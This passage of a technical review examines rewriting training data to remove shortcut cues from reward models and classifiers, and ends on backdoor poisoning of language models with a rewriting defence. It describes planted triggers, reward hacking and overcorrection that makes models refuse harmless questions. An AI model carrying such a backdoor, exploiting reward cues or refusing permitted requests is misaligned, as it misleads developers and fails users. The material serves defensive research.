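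Limiting the treatment to cues that the models overvalue also helps. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained one set of models on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for humans, and the skew for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% for humans. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average.

### Discovering the cues and checking the rewrites

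Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five cues in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues automatically by training a language model to describe why a reward model scores one answer above another. This explainer first learns from descriptions written by GPT-4o. A rewriter then tests each of the explainer's descriptions by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, the description counts as supported, and further training favours supported descriptions.

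For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so each description needs testing before anyone acts on it.

A description that passes may refer to a real merit, such as answering the question directly. To separate cues from merits, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs and kept only descriptions from pairs where the reward model and people preferred different answers. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered the remaining descriptions. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six suspected cues, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details and stating a precise level of uncertainty.

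For training, GPT-4o again adds the cue to rejected answers. A second GPT-4o call then compares each rewrite with the chosen answer, with the two in random order. A pair passes only if the chosen answer is rated better in substance and the cue is found only in the rewrite. This guards against padding that turns out to be useful. Of about 3,000 pairs sampled for RM-Mistral-7B, 500 for each cue, 775 remained after this check and a limit on length. As in RAZOR, the same model does both the rewriting and the checking.

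He and colleagues mixed the accepted pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they also trained a control on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. Both tests in the table measure resistance to superficial cues, in percent.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
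| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| Skywork-V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| Skywork-V2 | JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone accounted for 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without this control, all of it would have seemed to come from the rewrites. On JudgeBiasBench, the rewrites contributed most of the gain for the first two models. The third started with a higher score and gained little from either kind of data. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general judgment, changed by less than two points in every case.

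Overcorrection remains a risk, most clearly for uncertainty, because here too the cue appears only in losing answers. In the paper's example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model, and the rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. The reward model is right to penalise an invented number, but if stated uncertainty appears only in losing answers, it may start to penalise honest uncertainty as well.

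### Rewriting the reasoning to follow a shortcut

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on preferred and rejected texts. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) applies the first design to this kind of training, using chains of reasoning instead of answers. Given a question and its correct answer, GPT-4o writes a sound chain of reasoning. It then rewrites the chain to reach a wrong answer through a named shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor is male or relying on word overlap. This yielded 15,388 examples.

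The method scores a chain by the average log-probability the model gives to its tokens (words or parts of words), multiplied by 0.1. If Δ is the score of the sound chain minus that of the biased one, the loss is

−0.7 · log σ(Δ) + 0.3 · max(0, 1 − Δ)².

The first term resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, and its gradient shrinks as Δ grows. Feng and colleagues added the second so that the model would keep moving away from the shortcut even after it had learned to prefer the sound chain. That term stops only when Δ reaches 1, which requires the average log-probabilities to differ by 10 because of the factor of 0.1. A typical token of the sound chain would then be about 22,000 times as probable as one of the biased chain, so in practice the term may hardly ever stop. Feng and colleagues warn that overcorrection could lead a model to refuse harmless questions that merely resemble a biased one.

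The two chains also differ in their final answers, one right and one wrong, so a model can learn to prefer right answers without learning to avoid the shortcut. Adding chains that use the shortcut but reach the right answer, and marking these as rejected too, would penalize the shortcut separately from wrong answers.

With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method scored 99.6% on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, against 51.2% for DPO. Three rival methods also scored 97% to 99%. Some of the training examples came from HANS, and although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the test examples, training on HANS's templates makes the test easier. On StereoSet and WinoBias, two bias tests that contributed no training data, the method scored 60.1% and 50.1%, no better than the best rival on each. The MNLI result is also uncertain. The paper's main comparison gives 98.1%,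 but another gives 65.9% for what appears to be the same model, since its other five scores are identical.

### Rewriting quality and leaving the cue unnamed

Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, changes the qualities that should decide between answers. It does not add known cues, so nobody has to list them.

For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, names five qualities that a good answer needs. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, it named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Gemini then rewrites answers one quality at a time, with instructions to leave everything else alone:

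- It improves the rejected answer in one respect. The improved version should beat the original.
- It worsens the chosen answer in one respect. The original should beat the worsened version.

In the global warming example, the less accurate version claims that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". Its length and layout stay much the same, so the reward model has to use the content to tell the two apart. The design also avoids a problem with the earlier methods. The rewritten answer is preferred in the first kind of pair and rejected in the second, so with equal numbers of each, the reward model cannot predict the label from Gemini's wording alone.

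Cues are hard to name in general because they depend on the question. Format is on the list of qualities here because the user asked for a table, but for many other questions it would be a cue.

Some cues change along with quality. A more complete answer is usually longer, so these pairs could strengthen the link between length and reward. Crome therefore adds ties. It takes two answers to one question, places them under an unrelated question and labels them equally good. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

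−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

which is smallest when Δ is zero. Both answers are now useless, so the longer one deserves no advantage. These labels are also hard to get wrong, because they do not depend on how well Gemini followed its instructions.

However, a reward model can satisfy every tie and keep its bias if it learns to reward length or lists only when an answer is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson for bullet points in much the same way, as rewarding them only when the content is relevant. The ties remove rewards for a cue on its own, but they do not determine how much a list should count when both answers are relevant.

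Srivastava and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version, in which every quality and every cue is either present or absent. With m rewritten pairs, k qualities and ℓ cues, the error in the learned reward grows roughly in proportion to

1/k + √( log(k + ℓ) / m ).

The number of cues enters only through a logarithm, so thousands of unknown cues would do little harm. But the proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a cue. That assumption fails in practice, which is why the ties exist.

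### Crome's results

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference data set, plus the pairs they created. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for a version built on Gemma-2-9B that reads both answers together. RewardBench has four categories. reWordBench changes its examples in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as by paraphrasing them or adding typos.

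| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| Chat | 97.90 | 97.12 | 97.54 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.64 | 71.05 | 72.30 |
| Safety | 77.48 | 74.70 | 87.14 |
| Reasoning | 85.88 | 87.27 | 94.39 |
| reWordBench | 59.97 | 64.68 | 72.71 |
| UltraFeedback, held out | 74.55 | 75.20 | 74.02 |

The RewardBench averages varied by well under one point across three training runs, so variation between runs does not explain the gain. Nearly all of the gain comes from safety and reasoning. The slight loss on UltraFeedback, like ICD's small loss on MNLI, is consistent with relying less on cues. With the Bradley-Terry formula, which scores each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrinks from 5.30 points to 2.00, and Crome does worse than RRM on Chat-Hard (65.83 against 69.15).

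Two ablations help explain the gain. In the first, Srivastava and colleagues removed or replaced the ties. Every version with ties did better than quality rewrites alone. Ties that placed both answers under an unrelated question gave the best RewardBench score. The best version on reWordBench instead used ties in which Gemini raised the rejected answer's content to the level of the chosen answer's but kept the rejected answer's style. These ties compare two relevant answers, unlike those with unrelated questions, but their labels are correct only if the rewrite matches the chosen answer's content exactly.

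The second ablation replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model. Crome then scored 85.15 on RewardBench against 82.53 for RRM, a lead about half as large as with Gemini. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method matters more than the rewriter's knowledge, but the drop suggests that their contributions are closer to equal. Some of Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer accurate or safe passes into the reward model through the rewrites. A control trained on an equal number of ordinary answer pairs judged by Gemini would show how much.

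Crome also helps when a reward model selects among several answers. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases and worse in 21.9%, with the rest tied. Harmful requests succeeded more often as the number of answers grew, but Crome slowed the increase. With Crome, the success rate rose from 32.2% with two answers to 39.4% with 32, compared with 42.1% for ordinary training.

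### The filter that collects wrong labels

Crome creates far more pairs than it uses, and filters them with a baseline reward model trained only on the original data. The baseline estimates the probability p that the labelled winner is better. Crome keeps the pair if p is below 0.8, meaning the baseline is wrong or uncertain. For ties, it keeps pairs with p below 0.3 or above 0.7. After filtering, the full training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

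Training only on the pairs that a baseline model gets wrong is meant to avoid spending time on pairs it already handles. But the baseline can appear wrong either because it made a mistake or because the label is false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewritten pairs have false labels and that the baseline identifies the better answer 90% of the time, regardless of the label. It will be wrong on about 95 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs. It will also be right on about 45 of the 50 mislabelled pairs, and so contradict their labels. About a third of the 140 pairs it seems to get wrong are therefore mislabelled.

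With a share e of false labels and a baseline accuracy of a, the share of false labels among the pairs it seems to get wrong is

e · a / ( e · a + (1 − e)(1 − a) ).

| Baseline accuracy | False labels among all pairs | False labels among pairs it "gets wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% |

A more accurate baseline raises the share of false labels among the pairs Crome keeps, because fewer of the baseline's apparent mistakes are real. Crome's baseline agreed with about 75% of the held-out UltraFeedback labels, which suggests that the first row applies. But pairs in which Gemini has deliberately spoiled one answer may be easier to judge, in which case the later rows apply. Crome also keeps pairs about which the baseline is merely unsure, and these lower the share of false labels. If the baseline is unsure about a fifth of the correctly labelled pairs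 it gets right, Crome keeps another 171 pairs, and the share in the second row falls from 32% to about 15%, which is still three times the original rate.

To guard against false labels, Srivastava and colleagues have a language model compare each rewrite with the original answer. The model returns "Pass" only if the targeted quality has changed markedly and everything else has stayed the same. In the global warming example, nine of ten rewrites passed. The one that failed was an attempt to make the rejected answer more concise.

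The checker also passed a rewrite that should have failed. The version meant to be less concise adds that greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation and keep it from escaping into space, which makes the explanation more complete. A reader could reasonably prefer it, although the original is labeled as better. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect rewrites add noise, but they give no error rate for the checker. In the earlier example of 1,000 edits, a checker that caught 80% of the failures left 5.3% false labels, close to the 5% assumed here, so the filter can still raise the share of false labels after such a check.

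An easy safeguard is to audit a sample of the pairs that remain after Crome's filter. Crome verifies the rewrites before filtering them, so an audit of all verified pairs would find few errors even when the training data contain many. The ties need less scrutiny. If the baseline strongly prefers one of two irrelevant answers, the tie label is almost certainly right, and the preference is likely to come from a cue.

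## Checking what a debiasing step changed besides its target

After retraining a reward model on rewritten pairs, developers usually check the correction by varying the targeted cue in some test answers and comparing the scores. This check can mislead if the answers also differ in grammar, tone or formatting, because the comparison then mixes several effects. Even if the result is right about the targeted cue, it may not reveal that a language model trained on the corrected scores has begun to exploit a different cue.

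### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute such as length, sentiment or complexity. It estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change, on average, if an answer gained the attribute and nothing else about it changed. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers does not give this effect, because the long answers in a data set may also be more accurate or better formatted. Asking a language model to shorten each long answer does not isolate length either, because the rewriter tends to tidy the text as well.

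Their clearest test uses an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change the opening of every review. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. The table shows one reward model's scores for two of the reviews.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
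| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, has no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

These two reviews are enough to show how three estimates of the vowel's effect differ:

- Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
- Comparing each rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

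Only the last estimate is close to the truth. Comparing the originals counts the effects of the typos, and of every other difference between the reviews, as effects of the vowel. Comparing an original with its rewrite removes the differences in subject, but one text is still full of typos and the other is clean. With two rewrites, both texts are clean. GPT-4o also made another unrequested change in the second review, turning the writer's girlfriend into an ex-girlfriend. She is still an ex-girlfriend in the second rewrite, so this change cancels out too.

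In general, let r be the reward model's score, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of a text y with and without the attribute. RATE's estimate for a text that has the attribute is

r( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − r( Re(y, 0) ),

and for a text that lacks it,

r( Re(y, 1) ) − r( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) ).

The average over all texts estimates the treatment effect. To see why the errors cancel, split the score into a part t, which depends on the attribute and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and a part e, which depends on everything the rewriter might alter by accident. For a text that has the attribute, a single rewrite measures

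(t₁ − t₀) + (e of the original − e of the rewrite),

while two rewrites measure

(t₁ − t₀) + (e of the second rewrite − e of the first).

If the rewriter's accidental changes are the same on average in both directions, the last bracket averages zero.

### When the errors fail to cancel

This argument assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the sample grows. A user still has to judge whether a particular rewriter meets them.

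The first assumption could easily fail for length. If a rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, and the reward model scores answers 0.5 higher when they have bullet points, then RATE's estimate for length will be 0.5 too high. More data will not remove this error, because it is in every pair.

The assumption also rules out errors that build up with each rewrite. Suppose the attribute adds 1 point, but each rewrite also adds 0.2 points of polish. For texts that start with the attribute, the version with it has been rewritten twice and the version without it once, so the estimate is 1.2. For the other texts, the reverse is true and the estimate is 0.8. The two errors cancel if half the texts start with the attribute, but if 90% do, the overall estimate is 1.16.

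The second assumption fails if, for example, typos lower the score more in a favourable review than in an unfavourable one. Because the rewrites contain no typos, RATE then measures the effect of sentiment in clean text, which may differ from its effect in the text people write.

Rewriting can fail in a different way when the attribute does not suit the text. GPT-4o was prompted to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. It produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

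Comparing an original directly with its second rewrite can reveal some of these problems. The two should have the same value of the attribute, so any consistent difference in score comes from off-target changes. Reber and colleagues found such a shift when they changed the sentiment of chatbot answers and changed it back. The same comparison works without a reward model, using length, reading level or the number of hedging phrases in a rewritten training set. But it misses changes that the second rewrite undoes. In the bullet-point example, the first rewrite turns a plain short answer into a long list and the second turns it back, so the comparison shows no difference.

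### What RATE found in real reward models

As Reber and colleagues added typos to a larger share of words, the estimates from originals and from single rewrites moved further below zero, while RATE's stayed near zero. In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be about zero. They sampled the reviews so that the share of long ones among positive reviews rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The estimate from originals changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's estimate did not change.

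The RATE paper repeated this design with helpfulness and complexity in human-rated answers, and RATE's estimate again stayed nearly constant. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on the reward model's score. An error that depends on the direction of rewriting would affect every step, so the estimate could be constant but wrong. The tests with a true effect near zero guard against this, but only for the attributes and rewriter they used.

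For several leading reward models, comparing the original texts gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller estimates of the effect of sentiment. Part of what looks like length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, which is cheap enough for routine use. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build their test pairs.

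The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to correct several biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including a tendency to score longer responses higher. By RATE's estimate, the correction for length was smaller than it had appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity, which nobody had targeted.

### Substitution and other outcomes

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study this kind of side effect in the policy, the language model that developers train on the corrected scores. They compare a policy trained with the original reward model to one trained with the corrected version, and classify the correction by whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether the average level of any other irrelevant cue changed.

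| True quality | Other cues unchanged | Another cue has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

This definition of substitution includes changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made answers less flattering would be a "contaminated" success. In practice no average stays exactly the same, and Lamparth and colleagues allow a margin for statistical noise.

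Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, as RewardBench does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot, in general, tell success from substitution or overcorrection, even if it includes every answer's true quality. The reason lies in how training uses the scores. Developers start from an existing language model and penalise the policy for moving too far from it. For a given question, the ideal result of this training is

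P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) · exp( r(answer) / β ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model's probabilities determine the outcome as much as the scores do, and a test on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere contains no information about them.

A simplified version of their proof assumes that a reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of length, β is 1, and the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then implies that removing the length bonus changes the average of any other feature by minus its correlation with length in those answers. The next table uses correlations of 0 or −0.4 for confidence and −0.3 or 0.3 for accuracy, which stands for true quality.

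| Longer answers from the starting model are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally confident, less accurate | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| less confident, less accurate | +0.4 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| less confident, more accurate | +0.4 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| equally confident, more accurate | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed test are identical in all four rows. Only the starting model differs.

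A correction can also change the scale of a reward model's scores without changing its accuracy on a fixed test. If it halves every score, for example, the ranking of answers stays the same. But halving r in the formula has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to the starting model.

Fixed tests can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying quality. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with a policy's performance when picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 with its performance after reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. A developer who sampled many answers per question from the starting model could predict the result of training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β).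 This works poorly when training is strong, because the answers that training favours may be too rare to appear in the sample.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a Skywork reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was

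r(answer) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting, then tested them on questions and prompts that had not appeared in training.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
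| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But on open questions, the policy became less accurate and slightly more confident, and its confidence became a weaker predictor of whether it was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. Two measures of how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user objected showed no clear change.

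Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Language models often add qualifications when they are unsure, which makes their answers longer, so a penalty on length discourages hedging. Reward models also tend to score the same answer higher when it is worded more confidently.

The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. If the small rise in confidence were a by-product of something else, the experiment would look more like overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether sounding confident raised the policy's scores, or whether the policy refused more questions. The four policies at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one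 policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Another of their experiments shows that a correction can improve the measure it targets but still fail in use. They tested the post-hoc reward calibration that Huang, Qiu and colleagues published in 2025, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to a set of general questions, this cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 for five reward models. But among answers to the same question, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the models.

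This could happen if questions that call for long answers also tend to get higher scores. Part of the overall correlation then comes from differences between questions, and subtracting all of it penalises length too heavily among answers to the same question. This matters because a policy chooses between such answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the corrected versions won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the uncorrected ones, so the effect on quality was small in either direction. ICD's target of zero information gain is also an average over a whole data set, so it could hide the same problem.

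### Does this apply to rewritten data?

Neither experiment used rewritten training data or retrained the reward model. One subtracted a fixed amount per token from the scores, and the other subtracted a fitted curve. The general argument still applies because the formula for the trained policy holds regardless of how the developer obtained the scores. A reward model retrained on rewritten pairs can perform equally well on a fixed test and still lead to different outcomes with different starting models.

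The experimental result applies less directly to rewritten training data. A per-token penalty lowers the score of a useful sentence as much as that of a useless one of the same length. Rewriting can be more selective, since a rewriter can add padding to the worse answer and leave useful detail in the better one unchanged. If the rewrites succeed, the reward model may learn to penalise only padding, and the loss of accuracy could be smaller. If the rewriter adds useful detail by mistake, the reward model may learn to penalise useful detail too.

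Retraining can also change all of the reward model's other preferences, as may have happened with complexity in NCSOFT's model. In the idealised correction that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, subtracting the length term leaves those preferences exactly as they were on the test data. A fixed test can detect changes caused by retraining if it measures the other cues.

The problem is simpler for classifiers because training does not change the texts they will receive. But a classifier can still switch from one cue to another. If negation and short length usually occur together in refuted claims, a classifier may rely on both. After a rewriter balances negation, the classifier can still use length to predict that a claim is refuted. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that suppressing one known shortcut in image classifiers increased reliance on another. A challenge test set that varies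 each cue separately would reveal such a switch.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. They found that none reported enough evidence to establish success by their definition:

- Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, two of them only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve reported better answers from the trained or selected policy but did not measure a stated set of other cues.
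- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

The survey's twelve methods include some that rewrite data, such as Crome, C2PO and a method by Kim, Oh and Lee that adds counterfactual preference pairs. The survey does not include Bharadwaj and colleagues' method or RewardExplainer.

The Crome study comes closer than most to providing the required evidence. A policy trained with Crome's reward model won 59.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test that adjusts for length, against 52.4% with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were about 4% shorter. When the reward models were instead used to select among several answers, refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with Crome. That is a small sign that another cue changed, but Srivastava and colleagues did not track confidence or flattery in the policy's answers.

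Failing to meet the standard is not evidence that a method causes substitution. Most of these papers appeared before anyone had proposed the standard, and few researchers had reason to make the measurements it requires. The survey does show that papers claiming to have removed a bias usually report evidence about that bias alone.

### Measuring the policy and several cues

Based on their definition, Lamparth and colleagues propose comparing the answers of policies trained with the original and corrected reward models. Developers should measure both quality and a list of cues chosen in advance, including at least length, confidence and flattery. Even if the comparison finds no unwanted changes, the policy may have changed in some way that nobody measured.

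Using each reward model to select the best of many answers from the starting model approximates full training with less compute, and is sometimes enough. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, or it may give high scores to answers that exploit them.

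If quality falls, applying the correction at partial strength helps to find the cause. If half the length penalty improves the answers but the full penalty makes them worse, the full penalty was too strong. If every strength makes them worse, length probably carried real information about quality. With rewritten data, a developer could vary the number of rewritten pairs instead.

### Auditing with a different generator

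An audit that uses edited examples is less reliable if the same generator also made the training data, because the model may have learned patterns in that generator's output. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same generator for their test pairs and the training data.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on X-rays selected so that the camera view predicted the diagnosis. In the most biased set, 81% of the images from one view showed effusion, compared with 0.6% from the other. They used one image generator to make copies of the training images with the view changed. As a precaution, they used a separately adapted generator to make the copies for the audit, which counted how often changing the view changed the classifier's answer.

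| Training data, strongest bias | Answers that changed with the view | AUROC on real images | Difference in AUROC between views, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.084 |
| With rare combinations duplicated | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.030 |
| With ordinary crops, rotations and colour changes | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| With view-changed copies | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.071 |

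By the audit's measure, the generated copies removed most of the classifier's reliance on the view. Results on the real images do not clearly confirm this. AUROC hardly changed, and the difference between views fell only from 0.084 to 0.071, well within the variation between runs. But that difference is a weak test of the shortcut, because the cue is the same for every image within a view and the classifier can rely on it without ranking those images differently. A better test would use real images in which the link between view and diagnosis is absent or reversed.

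The two generators may also share flaws that a classifier could learn, because both were versions of the same model, RadCF, adapted to the same collection of X-rays. For text, a rewriter from another developer would be safer, though different language models also leave some of the same traces.

The result of a check also depends on which classifier is used. Xing and colleagues had six independently trained classifiers judge whether RadCF had succeeded in adding or removing effusion. On the same images, the success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, but the classifiers ranked the competing generators in almost the same order. This kind of audit is therefore better for ranking corrections by how much reliance on a cue they leave than for measuring that reliance.

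## Rewriting poisoned data, and hidden traits passed on by the rewriter

Most shortcut cues arise by accident, from annotators' habits or the way hospitals assign patients, but an attacker can also plant one on purpose. In a backdoor attack, some training examples pair a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger, with a harmful response. The trigger then acts as a shortcut cue, like "did not" in FEVER.

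Planted cues are harder to find. Counting phrases reveals "did not" because ordinary claims contain it, but a planted trigger can be a phrase that ordinary text never contains. A model with a backdoor may therefore pass every test that lacks the trigger. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative responses to triggered queries from 0% to 40%. They also cite evidence that backdoors can survive later safety training, so they try to remove the poison before any training.

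### Rewriting with harmless examples in view

Their method, open-book benign rewriting, treats every training example alike. Nobody has to know the trigger or pick out the poisoned examples.

1. An embedding model finds the three texts most similar to the training example in UltraFeedback, which serves here as a stock of harmless text.
2. The rewriter receives a safety instruction, the three harmless texts and the training example. The instruction states that an attacker has altered the text, and asks for a terse version without the malicious intent.
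3. The rewrite replaces the original, and fine-tuning uses the rewritten data.

The rewriter was a version of Llama 3 8B that its maker had modified not to refuse requests, presumably because refusals would be useless as training text. Closed-book rewriting uses nearly the same instruction but no harmless examples.

Halloran and Bhatt prove that the harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. They assume that the rewriter is in one of two hidden states, benign or malicious, and apply Bayes' rule:

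odds of benign with examples = [ P(examples | benign) / P(examples | malicious) ] · odds of benign without examples.

If the odds without examples are 1.5 (a probability of 60%) and the ratio in brackets is 2, the odds rise to 3 (a probability of 75%). They argue that the ratio exceeds 1 because the examples come from a harmless collection.

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the examples given both the state and the training text, but the proof leaves out the text. Because the method chooses examples that resemble the text, these examples may be almost equally likely in either state, and the ratio could be close to 1. The proof also assumes that the examples affect the rewrite only through the hidden state, but a language model can copy from its examples or drop content because of them.

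Even if the theorem holds, it concerns whether the rewrite is harmless, and a trigger can be harmless in itself. For example, a rewrite that kept the phrase "Current year: 2024", one of the triggers in the experiments, could still count as harmless.

### Results against fixed triggers

Halloran and Bhatt tested five known backdoor attacks on four small open models. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. An attack succeeds if the model does not refuse a request that contains the trigger. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

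| Model | No defence | Plain paraphrase | Closed-book rewriting | Open-book rewriting | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.5 | 50.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 68.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 47.0 | 50.8 | 44.6 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.1 | 37.7 | 35.6 | 30.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.7 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 16.5 | 76.1 | 14.7 |
| Average | 74.6 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 30.7 | 68.6 | 49.0 |

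Open-book rewriting lowered the average by 43.9 points. Plain paraphrasing, with the instruction "Paraphrase the following text", accounted for 33.6 of those points. The safety instruction added less than a point, and the harmless examples added 9.5. As with CoBA, much of the benefit came from rewording alone, which makes sense here because rewording easily changes a fixed phrase.

Nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded, and the trigger may not have caused all of those successes. A model that has become more compliant in general would also refuse fewer triggered requests. Comparing the same requests with and without the trigger would separate the two effects, but Halloran and Bhatt do not report that comparison. The high share of poisoned examples also makes the results hard to apply to a large data set in which one example in a thousand is poisoned.

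CROW changes the training procedure to keep the model's layers consistent with one another, and CleanGen replaces suspicious words while the trained model is writing. Of two simpler defences, lowering the model's numerical precision left an average attack success rate of 71.5%, and varying the randomness of its output left 67.1%. None of these defences filters the training data, so the experiment does not show whether rewriting suspect examples works better than deleting them. Deletion loses whatever was useful in an example and depends on detecting the poison. Rewriting every example avoids both problems but also alters the clean ones.

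In one timed test, open-book rewriting raised the total running time from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen raised it to 33.7. Rewriting 800 examples took 1.1 minutes, so a million would take roughly a day on the same graphics processor. CleanGen adds time whenever the model writes an answer.

Halloran and Bhatt tested whether rewriting harms ordinary ability by rewriting LIMA, a clean set of instructions and answers, and training the four models on the result. Each model's average score across seven benchmarks was between 0.04 points lower and 1.5 points higher than after training on the original. Six of the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense that a model acquires before fine-tuning, so their scores would change little even if rewriting had damaged the data. The seventh tests instruction following, and scores on it rose by 0.5 to 3.0 points.

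### Triggers that survive a faithful rewrite

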